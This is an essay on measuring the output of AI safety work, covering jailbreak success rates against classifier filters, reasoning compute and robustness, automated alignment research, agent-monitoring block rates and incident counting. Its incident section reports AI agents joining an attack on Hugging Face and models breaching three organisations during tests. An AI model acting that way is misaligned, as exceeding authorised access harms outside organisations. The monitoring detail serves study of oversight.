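The best measurements of what safety inputs achieve come from tests of particular safeguards. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's filters for screening users' requests and a model's answers. In the test, 86 percent of attempts to obtain harmful information succeeded without the filters, and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters had two drawbacks. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, and they raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, which left some customers without an answer they could have used.

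Dividing one change by the other gives 3.4 fewer successes per 100 attempts for each percent of extra compute. This is an average rather than a marginal product, because the study only compared having the filters with not having them. It cannot show whether half the extra compute would have stopped nearly as many attempts. More efficient filters could also give the same protection with much less compute, which would shift the whole production function.

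The test's success rate is only an indirect measure of realised safety. At a rate of 4.4 percent, 1,000 harmful requests would produce 44 successes and 100,000 would produce 4,400. The test also used artificial requests, whereas real attackers can change their methods once they meet a filter. But most successes would harm nobody, because the person would still need materials, skill and a willingness to use the answer. The filters might prevent a lot of harm or very little, depending on how many capable people would otherwise have acted.

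Compute can also make a model itself more resistant to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models more compute for reasoning before they answered. In many of the tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were important exceptions. This comes closer to a production function than the filter study does, because the researchers varied the input by degrees. Because of the exceptions, though, no single elasticity describes all attacks.

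For research, the relation between input and result is less direct. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weaker AI model has to train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train systems more able than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

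score = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could get 80, a score of 50 percent means the strong model reached 70. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports that human researchers scored 23 percent after seven days and the nine copies scored 97 percent in five. In the example, those scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent of answers right.

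The copies used $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of research, or $22.50 an hour. The "4x" in the headline compares only the scores. A comparison of productivity would also need the cost of the human researchers and of the people who set up the problem for the models. Still, an hour of this research costs far less than an hour of a specialist's time, which counts against Gan's assumption that AI speeds up capability research tenfold and doesn't speed up safety research at all.

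The problem may have suited the models particularly well because it has a numerical score they can keep trying to raise. Much safety research has no such score, and part of the work is deciding what to measure. The result also shows only that the models solved a research problem. To find out how the $18,000 affected safety, Anthropic would have to train one model with the new method and a similar one without it, then compare how often each caused harm in use.

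Anthropic also publishes figures on how it monitors its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026, one system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions before they acted on them and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged one or two records in every 1,000, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers, Business Today reports. Some blocked decisions may have been harmless, and the counts exclude harmful decisions that both systems missed. A rise in blocks could mean that the agents had become more dangerous or that the monitoring had improved.

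### Counting incidents

Harm that has already occurred might seem a better measure of safety than test scores, and an economist might hope to plot incidents against safety spending year by year. The 2026 incidents harmed real organisations, and such incidents are much more frequent than catastrophes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

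The number of incidents that the public hears about is a product of four things:

disclosed incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share disclosed

Only the rate at which each agent causes incidents measures how safe the agents are. Suppose a company uses ten times as many agents as the year before and halves that rate. Better monitoring raises the share of incidents it detects from 20 to 60 percent, and the company still discloses every incident it detects. The number of disclosed incidents rises fifteenfold, for example from 2 to 30, even though each agent is twice as safe.

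All four quantities seem to have changed in 2026. Exposure probably grew quickly. The share of Anthropic's AI research led by its models rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and by then about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. More capable agents can attempt things earlier ones could not, so the rate per agent may have risen even where safeguards improved. Detection depends on how hard companies look. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July went back to April, so a June count would have missed them.

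Companies also disclosed more. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and released six. On 9 October Anthropic published a report on its *Alignment* page about unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. The number of known incidents would therefore rise in the autumn of 2026 even if the agents had behaved as they did in the spring.

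It is also unclear what to count. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or 700, and neither number reflects how much damage it did. A single agent that deletes a hospital's records would matter more than hundreds that look at files they should not have opened. Weighting each incident by its cost would give a better series, much as working days lost are more informative than a count of injuries, but the victims would have to estimate their losses.

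Safety work can also create exposure. The Hugging Face attack and the three breaches at other organisations all happened during tests of what the models could do in cybersecurity. Companies run such tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so a company that tests more may have more incidents. Some of the harm came from the tests themselves, although a researcher could mistake this for reverse causation. Similarly, the Fermi reactor partially melted down because of a plate that its designers had added for safety. Pauses reduce exposure, so incidents should fall in the weeks when agents are not running, but that fall would not be evidence that the agents will be safer when work resumes.

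Incident counts could still become useful if companies also published exposure. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would provide one measure of exposure, the number of chip-hours spent on each kind of work. A researcher could then compare incidents per million chip-hours on the same kind of task before and after a company adopted a new safeguard. Ideally, the company would first introduce the safeguard for randomly chosen groups of agents, so that agents with and without it ran on the same model, in the same month and under the same monitoring.

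Outside assessors could make the share of incidents that companies disclose more stable. According to thezvi's account of the agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The reports may therefore describe incidents that OpenAI would not have published itself, which would raise the count of disclosed incidents again in the first year.
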